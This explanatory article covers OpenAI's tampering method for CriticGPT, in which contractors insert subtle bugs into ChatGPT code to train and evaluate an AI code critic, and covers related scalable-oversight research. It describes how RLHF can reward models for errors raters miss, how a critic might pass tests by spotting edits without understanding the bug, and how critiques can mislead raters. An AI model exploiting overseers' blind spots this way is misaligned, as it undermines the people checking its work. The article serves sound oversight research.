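# Tampering in CriticGPT: human-inserted bugs for training and testing AI critics

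## What problem was tampering meant to solve?

Tampering is a way of producing data to train and test AI models that review code. A contractor takes code written by a language model, inserts a subtle bug, and describes the bug in a note, as a code reviewer would. This makes it possible to check whether a critique of the code points out that bug. The procedure comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, June 2024) describes how OpenAI used it to train CriticGPT, a version of the GPT-4 language model that writes critiques of code.

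For CriticGPT, people deliberately tampered with code from ChatGPT by inserting bugs. This is different from the "reward tampering" that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes about in AI safety, where an AI system interferes with the signal that scores its own behaviour.

### What raters miss

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes several answers to the same question, and people rate them against each other. People can't rate every answer produced during training, so developers use the ratings they have to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would rate higher. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers highly. RLHF depends on judging an answer being quicker and easier than writing an ideal one, which is usually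 true.

The ratings are also the only step in this loop where anyone checks whether an answer is correct. If raters miss a certain kind of error, the reward model gives high scores to answers that contain it, and the optimisation produces more of them. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the CriticGPT paper and worked on alignment at OpenAI, said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that people reward what they believe, and because some of what they believe is false, "you're rewarding the model to basically lie". Training can also discourage the model from bringing up something true that the rater has never heard of, such as a fact about biology.

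The raters' job gets harder as models improve. OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), explained that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it gets more accurate. This is partly because the obvious mistakes are gone, but training also contributes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about AI agents doing safety research, warns that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes where human reviewers are worst at spotting them. The same logic applies to code. Training removes the bugs that raters catch, while the ones they miss stay or are even rewarded.

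Scalable oversight means methods that help people correctly judge AI outputs that are too hard to judge unaided. About the simplest such method is a critic, a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique pointing out errors in the answer. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a Python function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", and CriticGPT points out that a directory with a similar name would also pass the check. A rater might never have thought of that, but can confirm it in a minute. The critic doesn't need to be right every time, as long as people can reject its bad suggestions.

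That last condition is a problem because a critic trained with RLHF also learns from human ratings. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, said people might accidentally train a model to write critiques that merely sound good, then team up with it and get better and better at finding things that merely sound like problems. Leike called the worry valid and important. He said researchers should build these systems and measure how large the effect is, which would require a way to measure it.

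### Tests without an answer key

In the February 2023 workshop talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) listed three requirements for a test of such help. The tasks should come from the real world, so that the result is about something that matters. They should be hard enough that people can't judge the answers without assistance. And they should have known right answers, so that researchers can tell whether the assistance helped. These requirements are hard to meet together, because if a task is real and people can't judge it, it's not obvious who would supply the right answer.

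Researchers had ways around this, but each gave up one of the conditions. Six-digit addition has a right answer that a few lines of code can check, but it is hardly a real task. Early experiments on debate, in which AI models argue in front of a human judge, mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories. The questions were hard only because the experimenters didn't let the judge read the stories.

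People can run code to see what it does. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike objected that many questions can't be tested this way. For instance, letting an AI agent act is not an acceptable way to find out whether its actions would harm someone.

Another method is "sandwiching", in which non-experts judge answers with AI help and experts grade how they did. Leike told AXRP that experts are sometimes wrong, that their time is expensive, and that in fields like alignment research they disagree about what is correct. OpenAI had also made a small attempt at sandwiching, asking people who couldn't program to find problems in code with an assistant's help, but the participants didn't know what to ask. Sandwiching can still be useful, but it stops working at the level of the best available expert, which is roughly where scalable oversight is supposed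 to begin.

### The misleading summaries of 2022

The technique that became tampering first appeared in an experiment on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, gave labelers (hourly contractors) a long passage, a question about one aspect of it and a short answer, and asked them to list everything wrong with the answer. Some labelers worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from a model trained to imitate human-written ones, and could adopt or edit any of them.

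Labelers found more to criticise when they had help. They criticised model-written answers 78% of the time and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unaided labelers. The help may have improved their judgement, or they may simply have become harsher after reading eight plausible-looking critiques. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell from the counts alone whether labelers were making valid critiques of poor answers or misleading critiques of good ones.

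So the researchers planted flaws by asking labelers who had written an honest answer to write a second one that was clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to recognise as wrong. It might contradict a hard-to-find part of the passage, or leave out an important but easily overlooked detail. The same labeler then wrote down the "intended" critiques, usually just one, that would expose the flaw. Other labelers, who hadn't seen the passage before, reviewed the misleading answer with or without help. Finally, the labeler who wrote the misleading answer read their critiques, checked whether anyone had found the intended flaw, and judged whether each of the remaining critiques was valid.

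One of the published samples is very close to what CriticGPT's contractors would later do with code. The question asks for the duties of two Azerbaijani institutions. The honest answer has the Ministry of Internal Affairs preventing offences by "the police service and ministry staff"; the misleading one is the same text, word for word, except that "the police service" has become "the judges". The unaided reviewer missed the swap and complained about two omissions. The reviewer with help caught it, using one of the model's critiques. (The honest answer wasn't perfect either. Another reviewer pointed out that it credits the Prosecutor's Office with a duty that the passage doesn't mention.)

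Labelers with help found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers without help (each ±5 points). The people who wrote the misleading answers considered about the same share of all critiques valid in both cases, 73% without help and 71% with it. Because labelers with help wrote more critiques, the number of valid ones per answer rose from 0.62 to 0.96. If the model had mainly been persuading people of false complaints, the share of valid critiques should have dropped, and labelers would have had no particular reason to find more of the planted flaws.

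The evidence is decent, but the task was easy. Reviewing one of these answers took people about ten minutes at most, which left little room for help to make a difference, and some of the planted flaws weren't subtle. In one sample, the passage says soldiers came for a girl's father, while the misleading answer says they came for her mother. Both reviewers noticed. The reviewer with help marked this as a critical error, yet gave the answer 7 out of 7. This is only one sample, but it suggests why someone might prefer to check whether reviewers found a specific flaw than to ask them for an overall score.

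### Leike's randomised trial

Leike's 2023 talk turned the trick into a general recipe, which he called an "RCT with perturbed answers" (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial). He credited it to a colleague in the audience whose name the transcript gives as "William Sonius", presumably a mishearing of William Saunders, the first author of the 2022 paper. It goes like this:

1. Take a real question that someone has put to a chatbot, together with the chatbot's answer. Nobody needs to know how good the answer is.
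2. Change the answer so that it becomes worse. Fixing a flaw would also work, but it is generally easier to add one. There are now two versions, and the experimenter knows which is worse and why.
3. Show an evaluator only one of the two versions, picked at random. Some evaluators work alone, and others work with whatever form of assistance is on trial.
4. Ask the evaluator to find the flaw, and compare how often people succeed with and without the assistance.

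The evaluator never sees the two versions side by side, since that would make the flaw easy to spot. The unaltered answers also matter because if every answer had a planted flaw, an evaluator who always reported a bug would look very perceptive.

Tampering avoids the conflict between the three conditions by requiring the experimenter to know less. They don't need to know whether the original answer is right, only that the altered one is worse. Leike told 80,000 Hours that you know this "because you made it worse". No expert has to certify anything, and the task can in principle be arbitrarily hard, as long as someone can still damage an answer and explain how. But Leike withdrew the phrase "ground truth" when Filan pressed him, and in the 2024 talk, where he used the word "tampers", he described the altered version as "most likely worse".

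Researchers can also use pairs like these to train a copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the original, then compare its accuracy with how often the model mentions the flaw in its critiques. Leike called the difference the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap would mean that the model can detect problems that its critiques leave out, so people relying on those critiques could miss them. Saunders and colleagues had measured a version of this and found a gap on the summary task that stayed about the same size as models got larger.

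One listener at the talk objected that any edit might leave traces, so an assistant could learn to notice that somebody had altered the answer without understanding what was wrong with it. Leike agreed that the flaws should look natural and that spurious cues could be difficult to remove, but he left open how much this would matter in practice. In the long run he favoured having AI models insert the flaws. That doesn't obviously help here, because an AI assistant may be good at recognising mistakes that a model was told to insert.

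### From test to training data

Leike presented the recipe as a way of testing assistance. McAleese and colleagues used inserted bugs for testing, but they also made them the bulk of the critic's training data, which needs a separate justification. ChatGPT produces plenty of code with real bugs, so it would have been simpler to have the critic critique that code unmodified and have contractors rate the critiques.

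"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" gives four reasons not to rely on contractors' ratings of critiques of ordinary answers. Style affects which critique people prefer, so a critic can win comparisons without finding more bugs. Critiques sometimes make obscure claims, such as how a rarely used library behaves, that contractors may struggle to verify. Contractors may also overlook an important bug that none of the critiques mention, and then they have no reason to mark any critique down for missing it. Finally, many answers contain no severe bug, so rating critiques of them teaches the critic little.

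The shortage of severe bugs is mostly a matter of cost. The other three problems repeat the original difficulty with RLHF at the level of critiques, since people who can't reliably judge code can't reliably judge critiques of it either. A known bug makes critiques easier to judge. The contractor who inserted it only has to check whether each critique mentions it, not whether the code is correct, and can see that a polished critique has failed if it misses the bug. But the contractor's note covers only the inserted bugs, so a critique's other claims about the code are as hard to verify as before.

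McAleese and colleagues wanted most of the training data to be buggy code that resembles what language models write, because the critic would have to review that kind of code. Existing collections of bugs wouldn't provide it. The researchers also wanted a method that would carry over to long, open-ended tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically. Most such tasks have no catalogue of past errors, but tampering needs only a person who can make an answer worse and explain what they did.

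## How were the bugs inserted and used to train the critic?

McAleese and colleagues started with questions and answers already in OpenAI's RLHF pipeline. They selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each, dropping any explanation ChatGPT had written. The answers that contractors tampered with were usually short, averaging about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 95% were no longer than 660.

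OpenAI chose code partly because people can more or less agree on whether a reported bug is real, which is harder with open-ended conversation. It also hoped to build an AI assistant for alignment research, and such an assistant would probably do a lot of programming.

A made-up example will help to follow the procedure. A user asks for a function that opens files only inside "/safedir", and this time ChatGPT gets it right:

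```python
import os

SAFE_DIR = os.path.realpath("/safedir")

def open_safe(path):
    full_path = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([full_path, SAFE_DIR]) != SAFE_DIR:
        raise PermissionError("File is outside /safedir")
    return open(full_path)
```

`realpath` follows any symbolic links (files that redirect to another location) to find where a path leads. `commonpath` returns the longest run of directories that two paths share. If the result isn't "/safedir", the file is outside "/safedir" and the function doesn't open it.

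### Inserting a bug and describing it

A contractor now makes the code subtly wrong. In the example, they change one line:

```python
    if not full_path.startswith(SAFE_DIR):
```

The new line is easier to read and gives the right result for most paths anyone would try. But it compares characters rather than directories. The path "/safedir_old/keys.txt" begins with "/safedir", so the function opens a file it should refuse. The documentation for Python's *os.path* warns against finding shared directories one character at a time and recommends `commonpath`. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a code-scanning help page, describes the same mistake in Java.

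The bug is realistic, since ChatGPT made this mistake unprompted in OpenAI's published example and professional programmers make it too. NIST's *CVE-2026-34451 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a prefix check in Anthropic's TypeScript software kit that let a model read and write files in a neighbouring directory.

The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. In the example, they might have written, "This check accepts any path that starts with the characters /safedir, including files in /safedir_old. Compare whole directories with commonpath instead." Contractors could insert several bugs into one answer, and they described each one.

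### One miss in three

Before moving on, contractors had to check that each bug wasn't too easy to catch. McAleese and colleagues gave them access to a critic and asked them to verify that it missed the bug in at least one of three separately generated critiques of the same code. If two critiques in the example mention neighbouring directories and the third only asks for better error handling, the bug passes.

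This filter is loose. If the critic catches a certain bug with probability *p* each time, independently, then all three critiques catch it with probability *p*³. The bug fails the test only in that case, so it passes with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time passes 27.1% of the time. If the rule had required all three critiques to miss the bug, those figures would be 12.5% and 0.1%.

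The rule changes little by itself. If contractors' first attempts were spread evenly from bugs the critic never catches to bugs it always catches, the rule would reject a quarter of them and lower the average catch rate from 50% to 40%. OpenAI also did not strictly enforce the rule.

Yet McAleese and colleagues report that collecting bugs this way made them noticeably subtler, and harder for both the critics and the research team to find. This may be due more to the feedback contractors get than to the rejection of bugs, because a contractor who sees three critiques of their bug learns what the critic notices and can insert a different kind of bug next time. The rule is also much stricter on very obvious bugs. A bug that the critic catches 99% of the time has only a 3% chance of passing.

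The rule also suits the next stage, when the contractor compares critiques. If every critique catches a bug, comparing them doesn't measure the value of catching it.

OpenAI replaced the contractors' critic twice during the months of data collection. Contractors wrote many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early version of CriticGPT. A bug that ChatGPT usually missed might be easy for its successor to catch, so each update made the same rule harder to satisfy. Some bugs were included because ChatGPT missed them at least once, so in later comparisons ChatGPT looks somewhat worse on them than it would on bugs that nobody had tested against it.

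### Rating the critiques

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the tampered code. Models wrote three, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions.

Suppose one model-written critique in the example reads, "startswith() also accepts neighbouring directories such as /safedir_old. In addition, realpath() does not follow symbolic links, so an attacker could use one to escape." Its first sentence is right, but its second is false. Another misses the bug and reads, "Consider handling the case where the file does not exist. SAFE_DIR should also have a comment explaining its purpose."

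The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on the six questions below. A 4 meant "I'm unsure" on every question except the last. The critiques and the ratings in the two right-hand columns are made up.

| Question | 1 means | 7 means | Critique that finds the bug | Critique that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it point out the reference bug? (critique-bug inclusion, or CBI) | definitely missed | definitely included | 7 | 1 |
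| Does it leave out any clear and severe problem? (comprehensiveness) | problems missing | all problems mentioned | 7 | 1 |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | no | yes | 1 | 7 |
| Does it contain a "fake problem"? (hallucinated bug) | no | yes | 7 | 1 |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise | 6 | 6 |
| How good is it compared with the others? | the worst | the best | 5 | 1 |

Contractors rated CBI separately for each inserted bug and explained their ratings in writing. More experienced reviewers checked a random sample of the tasks, covering 14% of the median contractor's tasks. For the overall rating, contractors were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

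The separate questions help raters compare critiques with different flaws. One critique might find a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another makes two points that are true but minor. A single score wouldn't show which flaw the rater had decided to overlook.

### What the known bug establishes

CBI measures whether the critique found this particular bug, which is recall for a single fault. The contractor's answers to the other questions still depend on how well they understand the code.

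To spot the false claim about symbolic links, a contractor has to know what `realpath` does or look it up. Knowing about `startswith()` isn't enough. In OpenAI's published example, CriticGPT correctly warned that users could get around the check with symbolic links, because ChatGPT's code used `abspath`, which only tidies up the text of a path. The made-up code uses `realpath`, which follows links, so the same warning is a hallucinated bug. A contractor who doesn't know this may reward a critique for its false complaint as well as its correct one.

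The inserted bug also doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct. The original version of the example has a weakness that nobody inserted. Someone who can write to "/safedir" could replace a file with a link after the function checks the path but before it opens the file. A critique that pointed this out would be correct, but a contractor who considered the original answer flawless might mark the problem as fake. If no critique mentioned it, the same contractor might well give full marks for comprehensiveness.

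McAleese and colleagues found that contractors were also biased towards their own work, typically rating their gold critiques higher than independent raters did, although they sometimes judged a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive than their own. Contractors weren't told who had written each critique, but they would almost certainly have recognised their own descriptions. For the evaluation, OpenAI made sure that nobody rated their own critique, and gave raters the original bug description to check against.

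The inflated ratings remained in the training data, where they may have encouraged short critiques. Gold critiques averaged 126 tokens, while the models' critiques of tampered code averaged 310. A gold critique describes only the inserted bugs, even if the code has other problems. The instructions also asked for concision, so it's hard to tell how much the contractors' high ratings of their own critiques contributed.

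### From ratings to a critic

McAleese and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ranking of the critiques, not their CBI ratings, so the known bug affected training only through the contractor's opinion of the whole critique. A long-winded critique that found the bug but raised many false alarms could still rank below one that missed it. The researchers hoped that contractors who knew about the bug would rarely rank critiques that way.

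The training data also included critiques of unmodified code. McAleese and colleagues describe the tampered share as the "large majority", but their table of token counts suggests a smaller one. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones, so roughly 56% were tampered with. The same calculation gives three model-written critiques for each tampered answer, as expected, and four for each unmodified answer, which had no gold critique.

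The researchers trained the critic from the same GPT-4 checkpoint (a saved state of the model) as ChatGPT, optimising it against the reward model with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic was never given the contractor's description of the bug, so it had to find the problem in the code.

Training alone leaves open how many problems a critique should report. Long critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more nitpicks and false alarms. To control this when the critic is in use, McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT writes critiques as a series of highlights, each a quoted passage of the code followed by a comment. The search works like this:

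1. Make the critic begin a highlight, so that it has to quote some part of the code, and generate four versions of the critique from there.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Make the critic add another highlight to each of those two, again generating four versions of each. Score these and keep the best two.
4. Repeat step 3 twice more. With four critiques from the first round and eight from each of the next three, there are 28 candidates.
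5. From all 28, choose the one with the highest total of reward score plus a fixed bonus for each highlight.

A larger bonus tends to select a longer critique. Suppose a critique with one highlight has a reward model score of 2.0, and a longer one with four highlights has a score of 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per highlight, the short critique is chosen, with a total of 2.1 against 1.8. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one is chosen, with 2.6 against 2.3. The bonus is the same whether a comment is right or wrong, so only the reward model discourages padding.

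OpenAI described the search as a way to balance "how aggressively we look for problems in the code". OpenAI can change the setting without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings that averaged two, three, four and five highlights, and used the four-highlight setting for the standard version of CriticGPT. The full critique of ChatGPT's "/safedir" code gives examples of the extra comments. Besides the path check, CriticGPT objected that the function opened files only for reading and that printing error messages might expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated how serious these other issues were.

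### Could the critic be spotting the edit?

At Leike's 2023 talk, a listener suggested that a model might detect that someone had altered an answer even if it didn't understand the flaw. This is plausible because a language model can calculate how probable a piece of text is, and *DetectGPT* (2023) showed that small changes to a model's own text usually make it less probable under that model. GPT-4 might therefore detect a line edited by a contractor just because GPT-4 was unlikely to have written it.

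A critic that relied on detecting edits could do well on inserted bugs and badly in real use. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, there is no edit to detect, and the faulty line may not stand out to a closely related model.

The problem is less serious for the critic than for a model that only answers yes or no, because the critic has to say what is wrong. Noticing that somebody had changed the `startswith()` line wouldn't earn a high CBI rating unless the critique also explained that the check admits other directories. But noticing the change would tell the critic where to look, which could help a lot in a short program.

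To look for obvious giveaways, McAleese and colleagues trained language models of various sizes to tell tampered code from untouched code. They tested these classifiers on equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. To make the classifiers as good as possible, they added a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data. Small models still did poorly, although performance improved smoothly with size.

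This result makes crude cues unlikely. If contractors had left odd spacing or a telltale phrase in most of their edits, a small model should have learned to use it. The result is less reassuring about large models such as CriticGPT. A large classifier might do better because it understands more bugs or recognises subtler traces of editing, and we can't tell which from its accuracy. Saunders and colleagues had raised a similar concern about their summaries, that a classifier might recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this person's answers tended to have flaws.

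Better evidence comes from the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. McAleese and colleagues found that critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of these cases, so critics weren't relying entirely on the cues that the classifier had learned. They might have been picking up other cues, and they might still have used traces of editing in the remaining 90% of cases.

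The 54% figure also casts doubt on the discriminator-critique gap, which Saunders and colleagues introduced in 2022, because that measure relies on a classifier to measure the model's knowledge. In the interview with Filan, Leike argued that with enough data a classifier should be able to extract this knowledge wherever it is stored, because training adjusts every weight in the model. But here critics described many bugs that the classifier had missed. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier wasn't enough to extract the model's knowledge, and they left study of the gap to future work.

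A more direct test would have contractors make harmless edits, such as rewriting a correct line in another correct way. If the critic reported more problems in those lines than in the originals, it would be reacting to the editing itself. McAleese and colleagues don't report this test, but they did try CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, in code that no contractor had edited.

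## Did training on inserted bugs produce a better critic?

Training on inserted bugs clearly produced a better critic of code with inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that raters comparing critiques of the same tampered code preferred CriticGPT's to human contractors' more than 80% of the time, and that CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs. ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques without special training, caught more bugs than the contractors but fewer than CriticGPT. These results are from 2024 and concern GPT-4-era models. The test bugs were also the same kind that dominated CriticGPT's training data.

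### The human baseline

The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per critique, and could run the code and look things up in reference manuals. They could also turn tasks down, but did so for only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English.

McAleese and colleagues read some of the contractors' critiques closely and gave three reasons why the contractors did worse than the models. The most important was that they made fewer comments. They also often lacked the relevant knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and some of the inserted bugs were very hard to find.

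The first reason makes the result a bit less impressive. A critique with more claims is more likely to catch any given bug, so some of CriticGPT's lead in critique-bug inclusion (CBI) probably comes from writing more. Writing more doesn't so easily explain why raters also preferred its critiques overall, because they had instructions to favour concise critiques without nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues are sure that some people could outperform the models, but these contractors are a sensible baseline because they represent the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT.

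McAleese and colleagues trained models of several sizes to compare the gain from critic training with the gain from a bigger model. Bigger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and so did models trained as critics. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute (the computing power used to train a model to predict text) to match CriticGPT running without its search procedure. They call this extrapolation naive, and it only covers inserted bugs. Even if the estimate is several times too high, training a critic took much less compute than training a much larger model would.

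### Bugs that nobody inserted

The second test used detected bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself, so the code contained no traces of editing for a critic to exploit. A rater in the normal ChatGPT pipeline had given each buggy answer a low score and pointed out a clear problem.

| Comparison on detected bugs | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
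| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

If there were no difference between the two sides, the rate would be 50%. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide as these 69% intervals, but would still stay above 55%.

CriticGPT's advantage carried over to real bugs, but the rate at which its critiques were preferred to contractors' fell from more than 80% to about 63%. Some of this drop was inevitable, because a detected bug is one that a person has already caught, which favours human reviewers. The set also leaves out the bugs that raters overlook, which are the main reason for having a critic. But a critic that had specialised in inserted bugs would also do worse here, and we can't tell from the preference rates how much each effect contributed.

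Some press coverage misread the 60% figure. OpenAI had announced that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". heise online's news article *CriticGPT* reported that people who use it for coding "perform 60 percent better". In fact, when another contractor compared a critique written with CriticGPT's help to one written without it, they preferred the first about 60% of the time. The contractors were reviewing code rather than writing it, and the figure doesn't measure how many more bugs they found with help.

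### Contractors with help from CriticGPT

In the team experiments, contractors started from a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. They often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

Critiques written by contractors working with CriticGPT were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The teams reported fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than CriticGPT did, though still more than unaided contractors. OpenAI could also have reduced these false alarms by setting the search to favour shorter critiques, but those would have missed more problems. For a given rate of false alarms, the teams' critiques were more comprehensive than CriticGPT's at the settings tested.

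Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, interpret the result less favorably, as showing that CriticGPT outperformed individual humans but couldn't help a team exceed the AI's own performance. Their reading is right about comprehensiveness, and the preference rates give no sign that teams did better than CriticGPT alone. But it leaves out the drop in false alarms, which matters if people will base their ratings on the critiques.

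McAleese and colleagues describe the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as "still quite high". OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug.

Hallucinated bugs can be hard to recognise. In one published sample, CriticGPT reviews a person's encryption code, which uses the Python package `pycryptodome`. It correctly points out that the code ignores the tag that would reveal whether someone had altered the message. It also objects that the code imports the package as `Crypto` instead of the "preferred" `Cryptodome`, which could cause a clash with an outdated library. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but not which. Presumably they mean the second, though it is partly right. The two libraries do clash if someone installs both, but `Crypto` is the normal name for this package. A contractor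 would need to know all this to decide whether to delete the comment.

Later research on other tasks suggests that people don't always filter out an AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On questions the AI had got wrong, groups of three unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% when raters saw a list of the AI's suggested answers. Raters who saw the list did better on questions the AI had got right. The comparison was observational, so these differences may have other causes.

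The type of help also seems to matter. In fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, web searches and quotations found by an AI helped people when the AI's verdict was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning made people more likely to repeat its mistakes. CriticGPT's comments include some evidence and some judgment, since they quote the code and then state what is wrong with it. If code reviewers behave like fact-checkers, some will accept complaints they would not have made themselves.

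### How much was due to tampering?

CriticGPT beat ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that tampering was responsible. CriticGPT's training data also included critiques of unmodified code, and ChatGPT had far more training data and compute overall.

For a fairer comparison, McAleese and colleagues trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with about as much training as CriticGPT. They even chose the checkpoint that caught the most inserted bugs on a validation set. CriticGPT still caught more problems with fewer false alarms on detected bugs, without using the search procedure. This is good evidence that ratings of critiques make better training data for a code critic than ordinary ChatGPT data.

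The comparison with the production version of ChatGPT was closer. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on detected bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to CriticGPT's smaller training budget and partly to its caution, as it made fewer claims and got more of them right. OpenAI likewise partly credits fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs for the 63% preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. On real bugs, then, some of what CriticGPT had learned was to leave out weak criticisms.

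None of this separates the effect of tampering from that of the other critique data. To separate them, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs, which is the most direct evidence that tampering helped.

This result has some caveats. GPT-4 judged these critics in place of human raters, and it might miss the same problems as critics from its own model family, but checking a critique against a written description of a bug is fairly easy, and the difference was large. McAleese and colleagues also tried only one compute budget. Removing tampered code may have left these critics with much less training data. By the rough estimate from the token counts, unmodified code made up only about 44% of the answers, and the paper doesn't mention replacing the rest.

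McAleese and colleagues suspect that critics trained without tampered data did worse because their raters disagreed more. When two contractors rated the same critiques, they agreed more about CBI than about nitpicks or comprehensiveness. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for low-rated ChatGPT code without a reference bug. They agreed much more when the code had an inserted bug and they could read its description.

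Disagreement between raters could hurt training. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two critiques 60% of the time. Two raters then agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 40% of the ratings favour the worse critique. If knowing what the bug is raises each rater's accuracy to 80%, they agree 68% of the time and the share of wrong ratings halves to 20%. A reward model fitted to the less accurate ratings will be less useful for training the critic.

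Tampering might matter less with more data, because the errors would partly average out. The bug descriptions also may not have caused the higher agreement. Inserted bugs tend to be more severe, and it may be easier to agree that a critique is bad when it misses a serious bug.

### What the critic learned to leave out

Inserted bugs were more severe on average than detected ones, and harder for people to catch. Raters judged human critiques comprehensive less often when the code contained an inserted bug. Both differences make sense because contractors tried to make their bugs subtle and checked them against a critic, while detected bugs were in the set only because someone had noticed them.

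CBI on inserted bugs was the main measure of progress for most of the project, so McAleese and colleagues checked whether improvements carried over to detected bugs. They compared each model's CBI on inserted bugs with how often raters judged its critiques of detected bugs comprehensive. Relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT without the search did better on inserted bugs than on detected ones. They report that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among inserted bugs.

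They don't say which types, but this could happen if contractors seldom insert a certain kind of mistake, such as a misunderstanding of what the user asked for. A contractor will usually favour the critique that finds the bug they inserted, so comments about the rarely inserted kind will seldom help a critique win and may count against it as nitpicks. The critic would then learn not to mention such mistakes, even if ChatGPT makes them often.

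This is an example of distribution shift, where a model is used on cases that differ from those it was trained on. The search procedure partly compensated for the shift by generally improving results on both kinds of bug.

### Beyond everyday code

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT, without the search, on a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

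This suggests that a critic trained mainly on tampered Python can find mistakes in other kinds of text. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so CriticGPT didn't necessarily find four times as many errors as the second raters. If it had flagged a tenth of all the "flawless" answers, for example, the confirmed problems would amount to 2.4% of them, less than the 6% that second raters found without help. SiliconANGLE (2024), a technology news site, mistakenly reported that CriticGPT had found errors in "24% of those datasets".

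Reviewers who had just read a critique may also have become harsher, which was also a concern with the 2022 summaries. This test had no planted flaws to check against. It does support using critiques to decide which answers deserve a second look. Critiques with high reward model scores were more likely to identify a problem and less likely to contain a hallucinated bug.

In another experiment, which did have an answer key, critiques did not significantly change how often contractors picked the correct solution to a programming problem. McAleese and colleagues took hard competition problems and sampled ChatGPT many times to get, for each problem, one solution that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Some of them also saw a critique of each solution.

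The researchers suspected that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because finding a correct solution to a problem this hard took many samples, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique. They also used an early critic without the search and didn't explore giving it much more compute. The failure is still notable because this was their only direct test of whether critiques help people reach the right verdict.

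Models have since become much better at finding errors in competition code. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, asked models to find inputs that would break subtly wrong contest solutions. The best succeeded on fewer than 9%, even though their ratings implied they could solve almost half of the problems. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, reported a success rate of 64.83% for DeepSeek V3.2, or 23.76% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The two studies used different solutions and tools, so the rates aren't directly comparable, and neither tested whether the models could help a human judge. But the null result from 2024 is probably a poor guide to what current critics can do.

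### From better critiques to a better model

McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether ratings made with a critic's help produce a better ChatGPT. They say an ideal evaluation would run RLHF with and without the critic's help, then compare the code the two resulting models write. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model.

They note that this might be wrong because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones. If many raters rely on the same critic, their ratings may all be wrong in the same way. Training could then reward whatever the critic consistently gets wrong, just as it rewards errors that unaided raters miss.

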